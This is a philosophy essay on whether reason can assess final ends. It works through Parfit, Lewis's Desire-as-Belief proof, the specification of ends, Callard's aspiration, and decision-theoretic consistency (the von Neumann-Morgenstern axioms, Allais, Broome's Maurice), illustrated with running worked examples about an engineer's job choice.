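Realists can accept that different actions are best for different people. Chappell lists happiness, achievement, friendship, loving relationships, success in one's central life goals and helping people in need as things that may be good regardless of what anyone wants. Marta would probably be happy on the barrage and Idris would probably be miserable there, so a realist could agree that Marta should go and Idris should stay.

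Parfit uses the same point to explain why people usually have reason to do what they want. Getting what they want often makes them happier, and they often want things that really are good, so we can't learn much from ordinary choices about which view is right. Suppose Marta would be lonely and bored abroad, and the finished barrage would be of little use to anyone. She knows all this but still wants to build it more than anything else. A Humean could leave her scores at 72 for going and 36 for staying. A realist would have to ask whether the achievement was worth the loneliness, and might conclude that she should stay.

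He couldn't work out this answer from Marta's preferences. He would need numbers for how good each outcome was, and Marta could be wrong about those numbers, as she could about the odds. Like Humeans, realists can judge her choice either by her beliefs or by the facts. According to Chappell, Parfit uses "rational" when judging by her beliefs and "ought" when judging by the facts.

### A man who turns on radios

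Realists also need to explain how people's desires relate to their beliefs about what is good. Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios suggests an explanation. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about the radios being on. Quinn's diagnosis was that the man didn't think of turning them on as good.

Parfit's example of people at the edge of a precipice is more familiar. If someone feels an urge to jump but sees nothing good about jumping, the urge might explain why she jumps, but it doesn't seem to give her even a weak reason to.

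Suppose the man felt wretched whenever he left a radio off. He would then have a reason to turn it on, but only as a way to stop feeling wretched, and a pill that removed the urge would work just as well.

So Quinn's example supports the claim that a bare urge gives no reason, which Hubin and Fehige already accept. It doesn't show that the man lacks a reason because he lacks a belief about goodness. He may instead lack the delight that Fehige requires, which he could feel while admitting that it was silly.

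### Lewis's proof

Suppose, though, that Quinn was right about what the man lacked. A bold realist might then say that valuing something is the same as believing that it is good. This would directly answer Hume, who argued that passions can't be contrary to reason because they can't be false. If Idris's attachment were a belief that living near his parents is good, it could be false, and evidence could count for or against it.

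David Lewis tried to show that no rational agent could work this way. He published his argument in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a simpler version in a sequel in 1996. The thesis he attacked was

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

Here *V(A)* is how strongly a rational agent wants *A* to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. *A°*, which Lewis pronounced "A-halo", is the proposition that *A* is good, and *P* is the probability she gives it. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, explains that Lewis ignored degrees of goodness to keep things simple.

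Consider a town councillor who gives a probability of 1/2 to the barrage being built and 1/2 to its being good if it is built. She sees no connection between the two, so she gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The proof then goes as follows:

1. According to the thesis, she wants the barrage built to degree 1/2, because that is how likely she thinks it is to be good.
2. Lewis assumes that learning that something is true doesn't change how much a person wants it to be true. If she learns that the barrage will be built, the strength of her desire should stay the same. Philosophers call this assumption *invariance*.
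3. The thesis must still hold after she learns this. The strength of her desire must then equal the probability that the barrage is good, given that it will be built.
4. So the probability that the barrage is good must be the same whether or not she takes it as given that it will be built:

$$P(A^\circ \mid A) = P(A^\circ)$$

At first this equation holds, because both sides are 1/2. Then a reliable friend tells her that the barrage will be built, or that it would be good, or both. This rules out the combination in which it won't be built and wouldn't be good, and she spreads that combination's probability evenly over the other three.

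| Combination | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Built and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The barrage is good in two of the three remaining combinations, so the probability that it is good is now 2/3. But it will be built in two of the three, and it is good in one of those two, so the probability that it is good given that it will be built is still 1/2. The equation no longer holds, although the councillor has only updated her beliefs in the standard way.

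Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis rather than the standard rule for updating. Saying that desires only roughly match beliefs about goodness wouldn't help, because the gap can be large, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*. If the councillor had started with probabilities of 1/10 instead of 1/2, the two sides would have been about 0.53 and 0.10 after the news.

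### What the proof leaves standing

Invariance is the easiest step to doubt. Once the councillor has heard that the barrage will be built, or is good, or both, learning that it will be built lowers the probability that it is good from 2/3 to 1/2. If she wants the barrage because she thinks it is good, it makes sense for her to want it less.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, make this point in general terms. They show that invariance conflicts with the thesis only when something's being true is correlated with its being good, and in that case there is no longer any reason to accept invariance. They also describe agents who satisfy both requirements. These agents treat what will happen and what is good as independent questions, and they learn only ordinary facts, such as whether the barrage will be built. The friend's news was different because it was about both questions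 at once.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that invariance is inconsistent with the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. This removes a premise of his proof, but it doesn't vindicate the thesis, because they also refute some versions of it without assuming invariance.

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's results but find a way around them. The proof assumes that "the barrage is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the news. But if the councillor means that she approves of the barrage, the truth of her sentence depends on her own state of mind, so the proposition it expresses can shift as her attitudes change. Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy a victory, because the shifting proposition needn't have anything to do with what is objectively good.

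The shift also makes disagreement hard to explain. If one councillor calls the barrage good and another denies it, each is reporting her own attitude and both can be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that somebody has gone wrong. That may satisfy some philosophers, but a realist who thinks goodness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes can't accept this account of "good".

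However, Hájek and Pettit also apply the idea to "right", in a way that suits realists better. A realist can say that what is good is the same for everyone, but the right option for a person is the one with the most expected goodness by her own beliefs. The proposition that an option is right for her then changes when her beliefs do, so her desire for the option can match her belief that it is right without contradicting the proof.

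Campbell thinks the mistake is treating "built" and "good" as separate facts that can combine in four ways. He argues that if the thesis is true, the probability that the barrage is good must equal the probability of a good outcome given that it is built. This probability is already conditional on the barrage being built, so learning that it will be built can't change it. Lewis could object that, as he argued in earlier work on conditionals, no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell replies that those results are controversial and that appealing to them would, in any case, be a different argument against the thesis.

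Realists have a simpler option. They can replace Lewis's formula with

$$V(A) = P(G \mid A)$$

where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens, and is the same for everyone. According to Campbell, Lewis called this view "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and never tried to refute it. Campbell suspects that Lewis was too committed a Humean to think it had any real chance of being true.

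This formula implies that rational people who share the same beliefs must also share the same desires. Marta and Idris could still agree that the best result would be for Marta to go abroad and Idris to stay, and both want that equally strongly. But Idris couldn't rationally want to be near his own parents more than Marta wanted him to be. Most people would find that too impartial, and Parfit himself didn't think it irrational for people to care more about those close to them.

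Humeans and their opponents may both be able to do without Lewis's thesis. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both should accept that a rational person wants things in proportion to their *expected goodness*, which differs from the probability that they are good. If Marta thinks the barrage is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, its expected goodness is 60, although she is certain that it is good to some degree. Humeans can presumably accept Broome's claim because they can say that Marta's own preferences determine how good things are for her.

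Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), but they too think his opponents can escape it. They suggest, for example, that the result applies only to extremely idealized agents, and that decision theory may not be able to express what the anti-Humean is claiming. So Lewis's proof counts against one exact formula for the link between desire and belief, and only if invariance is true. It doesn't show that there are no facts about what is worth wanting.

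Parfit's remarks to Cogito suggest that he could accept the proof without changing his view, because he denies that beliefs about reasons always motivate people. He borrows an example from Korsgaard of a woman so depressed that she doesn't care about anything. She can still believe she has a reason to act, because she will regret it later if she doesn't. Parfit says realists can explain why such beliefs usually motivate people by supposing that most people have a standing desire to do what they believe they have reason to do.

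The man who ignores Tuesdays might lack that desire. He could come to believe that he has every reason to choose the Wednesday operation and still feel no inclination to do so. Parfit would say that he has the reason anyway, whereas Williams would say that he has it only if sound deliberation could lead him from something he already cares about to choosing Wednesday. Parfit's description of the man doesn't guarantee that it could.

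## The view that reasoning can revise final ends

Most people are vaguer about their ends than the man who ignores Tuesdays, and philosophers who hold the deliberative view think this leaves room for reasoning. They claim only that people can reason well or badly about their ends, starting from the ones they already have. They don't claim to have an argument that would convince someone who cares about nothing relevant. Humeans usually reply that some value the person already holds guides this reasoning. If they are right, reasoning about ends is only an indirect way of serving ends that nobody has justified.

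### Making a vague end definite

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. Aurel Kolnai argued the opposite in his essay "Deliberation Is of Ends". He pointed out that almost any way of achieving one end affects others, so someone choosing means is usually also comparing ends.

David Wiggins thought Aristotle's readers had understood "means" too narrowly. Someone with a headache knows what relief would be and only needs to find out what would bring it, but someone who wants a good life may not know what would count as one, and no information about causes will help until she has some idea. Working out what would count as achieving an end is called *specification*. In Henry Richardson's use of the term, roughly, a narrower end specifies a broader one if achieving the narrower end would always count as achieving the broader one, and the added detail is relevant to the broader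 end.

A person could specify "a good life" in thousands of ways, so she needs a non-arbitrary way to choose. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, takes its answer from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom. She should choose the specification that gives the best fit among all her ends, and trained perception will help her notice which of them are at stake in the situation. Richardson thinks people can specify even their ultimate ends this way.

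Consider Marta, who wants to build things that nobody has built before. A developer offers her the chance to build the world's tallest empty tower. Nobody has built one that tall, so the tower satisfies her end as she has always described it, but the offer bores her. She realises that she isn't sure what she meant, and considers three possibilities:

| Specification | Fit with her other ends |
|---|---|
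| Build anything that is the first of its kind | Poor, because it includes the tower and she wants her work to be useful |
| Build the first of its kind and become known for it | Poor, because she dislikes publicity and likes sharing credit with her team |
| Solve a problem that people need solved and no engineer has solved | Good, because she enjoys hard problems and wants to be useful |

She settles on solving unsolved problems. The barrage still counts, but so does strengthening an old sea wall at home by an untried method, work she had thought of as routine. She therefore raises her utility for staying in her present job from 40 to 85. The expected utility of staying is now 0.9 × 85 = 76.5, against 72 for going. Staying is now the best action by her own values, although she has learned nothing new about the odds or either job.

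Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, denies that this kind of reasoning assesses final ends. In one of his examples, a man can wonder whether his tie should be maroon and never ask whether he should be wearing a suit at all. The suit stays the same whichever tie he chooses, but Marta's end does change, because it used to be unclear whether the sea wall counted and now it does. Still, Schmidtz is right that she never asked whether solving new problems was worth caring about. If every specification had clashed with something she cared about more, she would have had to ask that question.

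Humeans can accept all of this. Williams already counted deciding what would make an evening entertaining as deliberation from a person's existing motivations, and Marta's wish to be useful likewise guided her when she rejected the tower. This reply succeeds, and it also explains why specification can't correct someone whose ends are all bad. If a vindictive man specified "a good life" as one spent ruining his enemies, that specification might fit his other ends perfectly.

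Some Humeans might go further and say that Marta's values contained the answer all along, so she only discovered what she had always wanted. But a colleague could start with the same ends, reason just as carefully, and decide that what matters to her is building in shapes nobody has seen. A Humean could insist that the two women must have had different values from the start. If the only evidence for this is that they reached different conclusions, then saying that Marta "was serving a value she already had" just redescribes the reasoning. The Humean could instead admit that their earlier values left the question open, but then those values can't fully determine what is best for Marta until she has specified them.

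### What a pause for thought is worth

Specifying an end takes time, and Marta may have to answer the firm by Friday. Under broad conditions, free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar result for thinking about one's values.

They use the *Jeffrey-Bolker framework*, a decision theory in which actions, outcomes and states of the world are all propositions. "Marta goes" and "the project succeeds" are both propositions, and each can have both a probability and a utility. Any proposition can be divided into more detailed ones. "Marta goes", for example, divides into "Marta goes as a designer" and "Marta goes as a site engineer".

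London and Mohseni add an operation they call *refinement*. The agent takes an action *A* that she had treated as a single option and divides it into two versions that she hadn't distinguished. She doesn't know in advance what utilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, she will give them, but she has probabilities for the possibilities. Their theorem says that she should expect to gain by refining the action she currently ranks highest, if refining it costs nothing and two main conditions hold:

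- *Refinement reflection*: her present utility for the action equals the utility she expects it to have, on average, after she has thought about it. If she already expected going to look better on reflection, she should rate it higher now.
- *Refinement uncertainty*: she thinks there is some chance that the two versions will differ in utility.

The proof is short. Let *q* be the probability that she would end up with version 1 if she simply chose *A*, where *q* is more than 0 and less than 1. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ:

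$$\max(u_1, u_2) \;\geq\; q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2$$

On average, the right-hand side equals her present utility for *A*, by refinement reflection, and the left-hand side is greater, by refinement uncertainty. So she expects to do better by thinking first and then choosing the version she prefers.

Marta's original score for going was 72. She would be equally likely to become a designer or a site engineer. She knows what both jobs involve, but she isn't sure how much the difference between them matters to her.

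| What she might conclude | Probability | Designer | Site engineer | Average | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jobs are equally good | 1/2 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Designing matters more | 1/4 | 90 | 54 | 72 | 90 |
| Being on site matters more | 1/4 | 54 | 90 | 72 | 90 |

If she accepts without thinking about it, her expected utility is 72. If she thinks first and then asks for the job she prefers, her expected utility is ½ × 72 + ½ × 90 = 81, which is 9 points higher.

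London and Mohseni also consider what the agent loses by thinking longer. If every round of thinking loses the agent the same amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should continue until the next round's loss would exceed its expected gain. If Marta expects three rounds to bring 9, 3 and 1 points, and loses 2 points in each, she should stop after two rounds, with an expected net gain of 8.

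The theorem depends on her being able to choose between the versions. If the firm assigns the jobs, she gains nothing by knowing which she prefers. She also has to trust her later judgment, and the mathematics doesn't establish when she should. Suppose a hypnotist would pick one of the two jobs at random, then make her love it and dislike the other. If her utilities were always 90 for the job she loved and 54 for the other, each job's utility would still average 72, so both formal conditions would hold and she would expect to gain 18 points from being hypnotised. London and Mohseni can exclude this case because they describe refinement as more careful consideration of what the agent already cares about. But that description isn't part of the proof, and the proof doesn't show that the new utilities are better justified than the old ones.

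They also apply refinement to conflicts between values that a person can't weigh against each other, such as honesty and compassion. If she divides "tell him the truth" into telling him bluntly and telling him gently, she may find that telling him gently is better than every alternative for both values, and then she doesn't need to weigh them. London and Mohseni prove that she has some chance of finding such an option, but they assume she already gives some probability to a range of cases in which one exists, so this result adds little to the example.

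The Humean reply is strongest here, and London and Mohseni come close to making it themselves. They say refinement makes the commitments an agent "already endorses" more precise, and they distinguish it from experiences that transform her preferences. In their main illustration, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, and neither acquires a new value. The model also treats an agent's present utilities as the coarse part of a complete set that would cover every distinction she could draw. This fits someone who has a settled taste and hasn't looked closely at her options, but it is less clear that it fits someone who doesn't yet care about anything that could decide the question.

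### Choosing something to live for

Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, who as a teenager had no idea what she wanted to do with her life but wanted to settle on a career. She decided to become a surgeon, and she now pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on a career a *maieutic end*, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieved it by acquiring another end.

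Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. Surgery can therefore be a final end for Kate even though she chose it in order to have a career, which might seem to make it only a means. Schmidtz cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get an academic job, but he thinks it implausible that he would therefore have to stop wanting to write when he retired. If Kate had wanted only prestige and then stopped caring about it, she would have lost her reason to be a surgeon. But she wanted to settle on a career, and her reasons for being a surgeon remained after she had done so.

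Almost any career would have given Kate something to aim at, so Schmidtz needs another way to compare careers. He suggests asking how much a prospective end would give a person to live for. This depends partly on whether the end would feel important to her, suit her talents, challenge her without overwhelming her, and lead other people to depend on her. Kate also likes playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it is unlikely to give her the sense of competence she gets from surgery. Someone who wants to be high on drugs all the time has a stronger reason to reject that end, because it would damage his ability to pursue anything and eventually to care about anything. When no option stands out, it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it, just as it can be rational to buy a car when none is clearly the best.

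Humeans will say that an existing desire steered Kate's choice, and Schmidtz agrees. He uses only means-end reasoning, and he says he is showing how final ends can be rational as *choices*, not as ends. So the Humean reply succeeds here too. But it would go too far if it implied that Kate still operates on people only to have something to live for. If she were offered another career at forty that would give her just as much to live for, and she could switch without difficulty, she might well refuse. Her refusal would be hard to explain if surgery were merely a means to that older end.

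Schmidtz also tries to show that nobody has to take even the starting point as given. People begin with an instinct to survive. Having something to live for strengthens their will to survive, so the goal of survival gives them a reason to find new ends. Those ends then give them a reason to survive, so each end has a justification in terms of another. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to a foundation.

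This is more plausible than the circle of money, health and work, because it describes how people could enter it. But Schmidtz still couldn't point to a mistake made by someone who became indifferent to the whole circle. He accepts that the argument doesn't work for people with no desire to live, unless some other desire can take its place. The argument also supports too many ends. A man devoted to a cruel leader may have demanding work that suits his talents, comrades who depend on him and a strong sense that it all matters. He has plenty to live for, and Schmidtz's questions wouldn't reveal what is wrong with his devotion.

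### Learning to love music

Kate wanted a career before she chose one, but Agnes Callard is interested in people who try to acquire a value when nothing they already care about seems to give them a reason to. In an interview quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2018), she explains the puzzle with the example of someone who signs up for a music appreciation class. The obvious reason to take the class is that classical music is valuable, but the student presumably doesn't see its value yet, or she wouldn't need the class. It seems to follow that nobody could have a reason to become interested in anything new.

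Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts two changes in her own life. She gave up vegetarianism because her relatives in Hungary always served meat and she wanted to be a good guest. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain. She calls this kind of change *self-cultivation*. When she began a doctorate in classics, the only reason she could have given was that she wanted a fulfilling life. She came to see what was good about classics by translating thousands of pages and writing Greek prose in the style of Plato. She calls this *aspiration*.

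Callard's example of an aspiring music lover is Bill, who takes a class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relax him or impress anyone. He also doesn't yet value music in Callard's sense. For her, valuing something means believing that it is good, responding to it emotionally, seeing it as a source of reasons and thinking these responses are warranted.

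Callard thinks that people like Bill act on *proleptic reasons*. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, quotes her description of a student who listens to a symphony because music is valuable and because she wants a good grade. Callard holds that these combine into one reason with two "faces", one reflecting what appeals to the student now and the other the person she is trying to become. Unlike a classmate who cared only about grades, the student wouldn't be happy to get an A without learning to appreciate music. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that such reasons are not internal in Williams's sense, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has.

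Katsafanas thinks ordinary desires can explain all of this. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed new things to enjoy, until he loved it for its own sake. At every stage, he had enough reason to run. The music student can likewise say that people she respects love music and that she wants to understand why. She can't say much about what makes it valuable, but Katsafanas points out that people rarely understand their goals completely. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, makes the related objection that a two-faced reason simply joins a reason the student has to one she doesn't have.

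Katsafanas explains convincingly why people start and continue, but it is harder to find an existing desire that explains what Bill is trying to achieve. A desire for new interests is too general. L. A. Paul has suggested that a preference for having new preferences might make such choices rational, but Callard objects that it would support emigrating or having a child just as well as learning to love music. A desire to understand what his friends hear in Schubert is more specific, but Bill could satisfy it by reading a book about Schubert and still be bored by the music.

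Bill wants to love the music himself, for whatever is good about it. If his teacher says that he is listening only to the tune, he assumes that he is missing something and tries again. A Humean can call Bill's wish to love the music an existing desire, and in a sense it is. But Bill doesn't judge his success by any value he already holds. He relies on the music and on people who hear more in it than he does. So the claim that an existing value steers the change does little more than redescribe aspiration.

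None of this shows that the value Bill ends up with is worth having. Callard says she is assuming that the changes she discusses are for the better, and she argues elsewhere that her distinction makes sense only for such changes. But a cult recruit could go through the same steps as Bill. He admires the members, senses that they see something he can't, works hard at loving their leader and accepts correction when he falls short. If Bill has a reason to continue and the recruit doesn't, the difference must be that music is worth loving and the leader isn't, as realists would say. If both have a reason, people can reason their way to a new final end whether or not it is worth having.

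## Whether consistent values settle a best action

Suppose Marta has finished deliberating. She knows what she wants for its own sake, and her values won't change before she acts. Even if nothing justifies those values, it seems that her values and beliefs should determine which action is best for her. Values and beliefs did determine this when she and Idris considered the post abroad, but only because each of them had a utility for every outcome. Decision theorists usually derive utilities from a person's preferences, which they can do only if the preferences are consistent.

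### Two engineers with the same ranking

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what consistency has to involve. Their theorem is about *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, a person's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
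- *Transitivity*: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if she finds A at least as good as B, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If *u* is such a function, so is

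$$u' = a\,u + b \qquad (a > 0)$$

So the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they were in Marta's first table, but nothing else about the numbers is.

Suppose the firm makes the same offer to Marta's colleague Petra, and that either woman could keep her present job for certain if she stayed. Both rank the permanent post first, the present job second, and coming home after a year last. This ranking doesn't tell us whether either of them should go. To find out, we can ask each woman how likely the project would have to be to succeed for her to be indifferent between going and staying. Marta says one chance in seven, and Petra says four in five. If we give the best outcome 100 and the worst 0, their answers determine the utility of the present job:

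| | Permanent post | Present job | Home after a year | Going, at a 60% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 100 | 14 | 0 | 60 |
| Petra | 100 | 80 | 0 | 60 |

Marta should go and Petra should stay, even though they agree on the odds and rank the outcomes in the same order. Marta's original utilities for these outcomes were 100, 40 and 30. Subtracting 30 from each and dividing by 0.7 gives the numbers in the table, so both sets represent the same preferences.

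The theorem doesn't favour any particular values, so a doctor who wants her patients to recover is no more consistent than a poisoner who wants them to die. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the reverse of those preferences will too, and we can represent the reversed preferences by putting a minus sign in front of each utility.

### What the numbers don't explain

Petra's utility of 80 for her present job only measures the odds she would accept for giving it up, so it doesn't explain why she stays. She might love the job, or she might find it dull and hate taking risks, and a friend would need to know which to understand her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard decision theories don't distinguish a dislike of risk from an attitude to how much of a good one gets.

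Her preferences may not even determine what she believes. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that differ on which of two events is more likely.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List explain a person's preferences by the properties she sees in each option and which of those properties matter to her. On their account, Petra might prefer her present job because it is secure. This explains her preference, but it doesn't show that security is worth caring about.

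One could instead treat utility as a measure of how good outcomes really are, which could then justify preferences as well as describe them. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, reports his objection that people couldn't use such a measure in practical reasoning. Realists would presumably disagree, but the theorem doesn't support their view, because it starts from preferences and doesn't involve goodness.

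### Redescribing the options

Many people violate independence without seeming irrational. In the best-known example, which the French economist Allais published in 1953, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. With slightly different sums of money, the lotteries are:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
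| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they might well get nothing either way. If we set the utility of $0 at 0 and cancel what the two lotteries in each pair have in common, these preferences require

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.33\,u(2500) > 0.34\,u(2400)$$

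No utilities can satisfy both. Lara Buchak responds by adding to the theory a function for how willing a person is to risk something bad for a chance of something good. If she is right, a person's utilities and probabilities alone don't determine their best action, because it also depends on their attitude to risk.

A more conservative response is to describe the outcomes differently. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel much worse than getting nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing. If we count these as different outcomes, we can give them different utilities, and the inconsistency disappears.

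Some redescriptions are plainly reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts an example from Amartya Sen about a guest whose friend offers her two pieces of fruit and keeps the one she leaves. She picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, she politely takes the small one. Her preferences form a cycle only if we ignore politeness. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out more generally that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses.

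But if any preferences can be made consistent by redescribing the options, a consistency requirement rules out no preferences. John Broome used this worry to argue against Humeans.

### Maurice at home

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An *extreme* Humean thinks that reason doesn't rule out any preferences, while a *moderate* Humean thinks that it rules out some combinations of them, such as those that violate transitivity. A Humean about values who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as rules of reason is a moderate Humean.

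Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, so they seem irrational. Maurice replies that he has been misdescribed. If he stayed home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward, but he wouldn't if he had only turned down Rome. So there are two outcomes here, and his real ranking is:

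1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking is consistent. But the woman who preferred bridges to tunnels, tunnels to dams and dams to bridges could use the same method, by distinguishing bridges chosen instead of tunnels from bridges chosen instead of dams. We could then fill in her utility table after all.

As Mamou reconstructs it, Broome's argument runs roughly as follows:

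1. If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences among the options they actually choose between.
2. To prevent this, a moderate Humean needs a rule about splitting. She could say that "home" is one outcome unless the difference makes it rational to prefer one version to the other. Or she could allow the split but require Maurice to be indifferent between the two versions.
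3. Either rule implies that some differences can't rationally support a preference.
4. But then reason is judging a particular preference, which Humeans say it can't do.

Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

The qualification in the first step matters because, once Maurice has split "home", transitivity constrains his preferences only in choices he could never face. For example, it still requires him to prefer staying home after turning down Rome over going mountaineering. He could never face that choice, because if mountaineering were available, staying home would mean turning it down.

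### Replies for the Humean

According to Mamou, James Dreier would ask Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice cares about looking like a coward, he may split "home" into two options. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and sees no important difference between the two ways of staying home, his preferences are irrational. Dreier would test this by asking Maurice to imagine choosing between those two ways, though he could never face that choice, and say which he would prefer.

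Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. Her explanation depends on distinguishing Rome when she could have stayed home from Rome when she couldn't, so Dreier's question about home is the wrong one to ask her. Mamou adds that it would be unreasonable to expect people to work through every such comparison to count as rational.

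This is a problem for Dreier's test, but his idea survives it. A Humean can say that a person may count two outcomes as different if she really cares about a difference between them, whatever that difference is. Transitivity then forbids cyclic preferences when she doesn't care about any difference that would break the cycle.

Broome could correctly reply that no pattern of choices would be irrational in itself. But Humeans who follow Hubin already accepted this when they judged Arnold at the spa by his attitudes rather than his payments.

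Mamou defends the moderate Humean in another way. Anyone who describes a decision claims to have included everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't make this claim for both the description with one "home" and the one with two. He can use decision theory to check whether he is consistent under either description, but not to choose between them. Mamou argues that the moderate Humean's claim is only about consistency within a given description, so Broome's question about which descriptions to allow falls outside it.

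This seems to postpone the problem. If nothing limits Maurice's choice of description, he can always choose the one that makes him consistent. Mamou acknowledges that a separate argument against Humeans might succeed at that earlier stage.

An experiment that Mamou discusses shows why some limit is needed. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. Most people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the certain option was worded as "400 will die", most preferred the gamble. These preferences are inconsistent only if "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome. Most of the people asked would probably agree, on reflection, that they care about how many people live, not about the wording. A Humean can then call them inconsistent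 by their own standards.

Humeans could also use a person's psychology to limit how her preferences are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the idea of choosing the description that best balances simplicity with fit to her other attitudes. If Maurice never minded looking timid in other situations, that would count against his explanation. This approach limits what we may reasonably believe about Maurice without limiting what he may want.

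Broome's argument doesn't seem to refute a moderate Humean who treats caring as a psychological state, but it does show that consistency rules out little.

### Options a person can't rank

Someone whose preferences contain no cycles may still be unable to compare some options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think that reason constrains the judgments people make but doesn't require them to judge every pair of options.

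Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. In an example from Gray in *Optimization and Maximization*, someone can't rank saving a life against winning a sum of money. If she were indifferent, adding a little money should make her prefer the money. But she still can't rank the two when the sum is larger, even though she prefers the larger sum to the smaller one.

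Sen distinguishes two things we might want from a choice here. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option is better:

$$\text{Optimal: } x \succeq y \text{ for every } y \qquad\qquad \text{Maximal: } y \succ x \text{ for no } y$$

In Gray's example, no option is optimal, because neither the life nor the larger sum is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, meaning that no available option is better, but the smaller sum is not, because the larger sum is better. If being maximal is enough to make an action best, this person has two best actions, and her values don't determine which she should take.

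Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have finished comparing their options. In his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, he also said that reasoning about a choice can sometimes properly end with a maximal option rather than an optimal one. Further thought might still help, as when Marta worked out what she meant by building something new, but it needn't settle every comparison.

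Choosing maximal options one at a time can lead to a bad result. Suppose someone has the larger sum and exchanges it for the chance to save the life. She then exchanges that for the smaller sum. Neither exchange gave her something she considered worse than what she gave up, but she has ended up with less money and saved nobody. To avoid this, she has to remember everything she gave up and refuse to end up with anything worse.

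When risk is involved, decision theorists can represent gaps in a person's preferences by giving her several utility functions. Suppose Marta can't decide how much her family should count against her work, and the firm now offers her a six-month secondment as a third option. Her expected utilities on two ways of weighing them might be:

| Option | If work counts more | If family counts more |
|---|---|---|
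| Go | 80 | 20 |
| Stay | 20 | 80 |
| Secondment | 40 | 40 |

Three rules give different verdicts on the same numbers. The first excludes an option only if another scores at least as high in both columns and higher in one, so it permits all three options. Isaac Levi's rule permits only options that come top in at least one column, so Marta may go or stay but may not take the secondment. Maxmin, a more cautious rule, requires the option whose lowest score is highest, which is the secondment.

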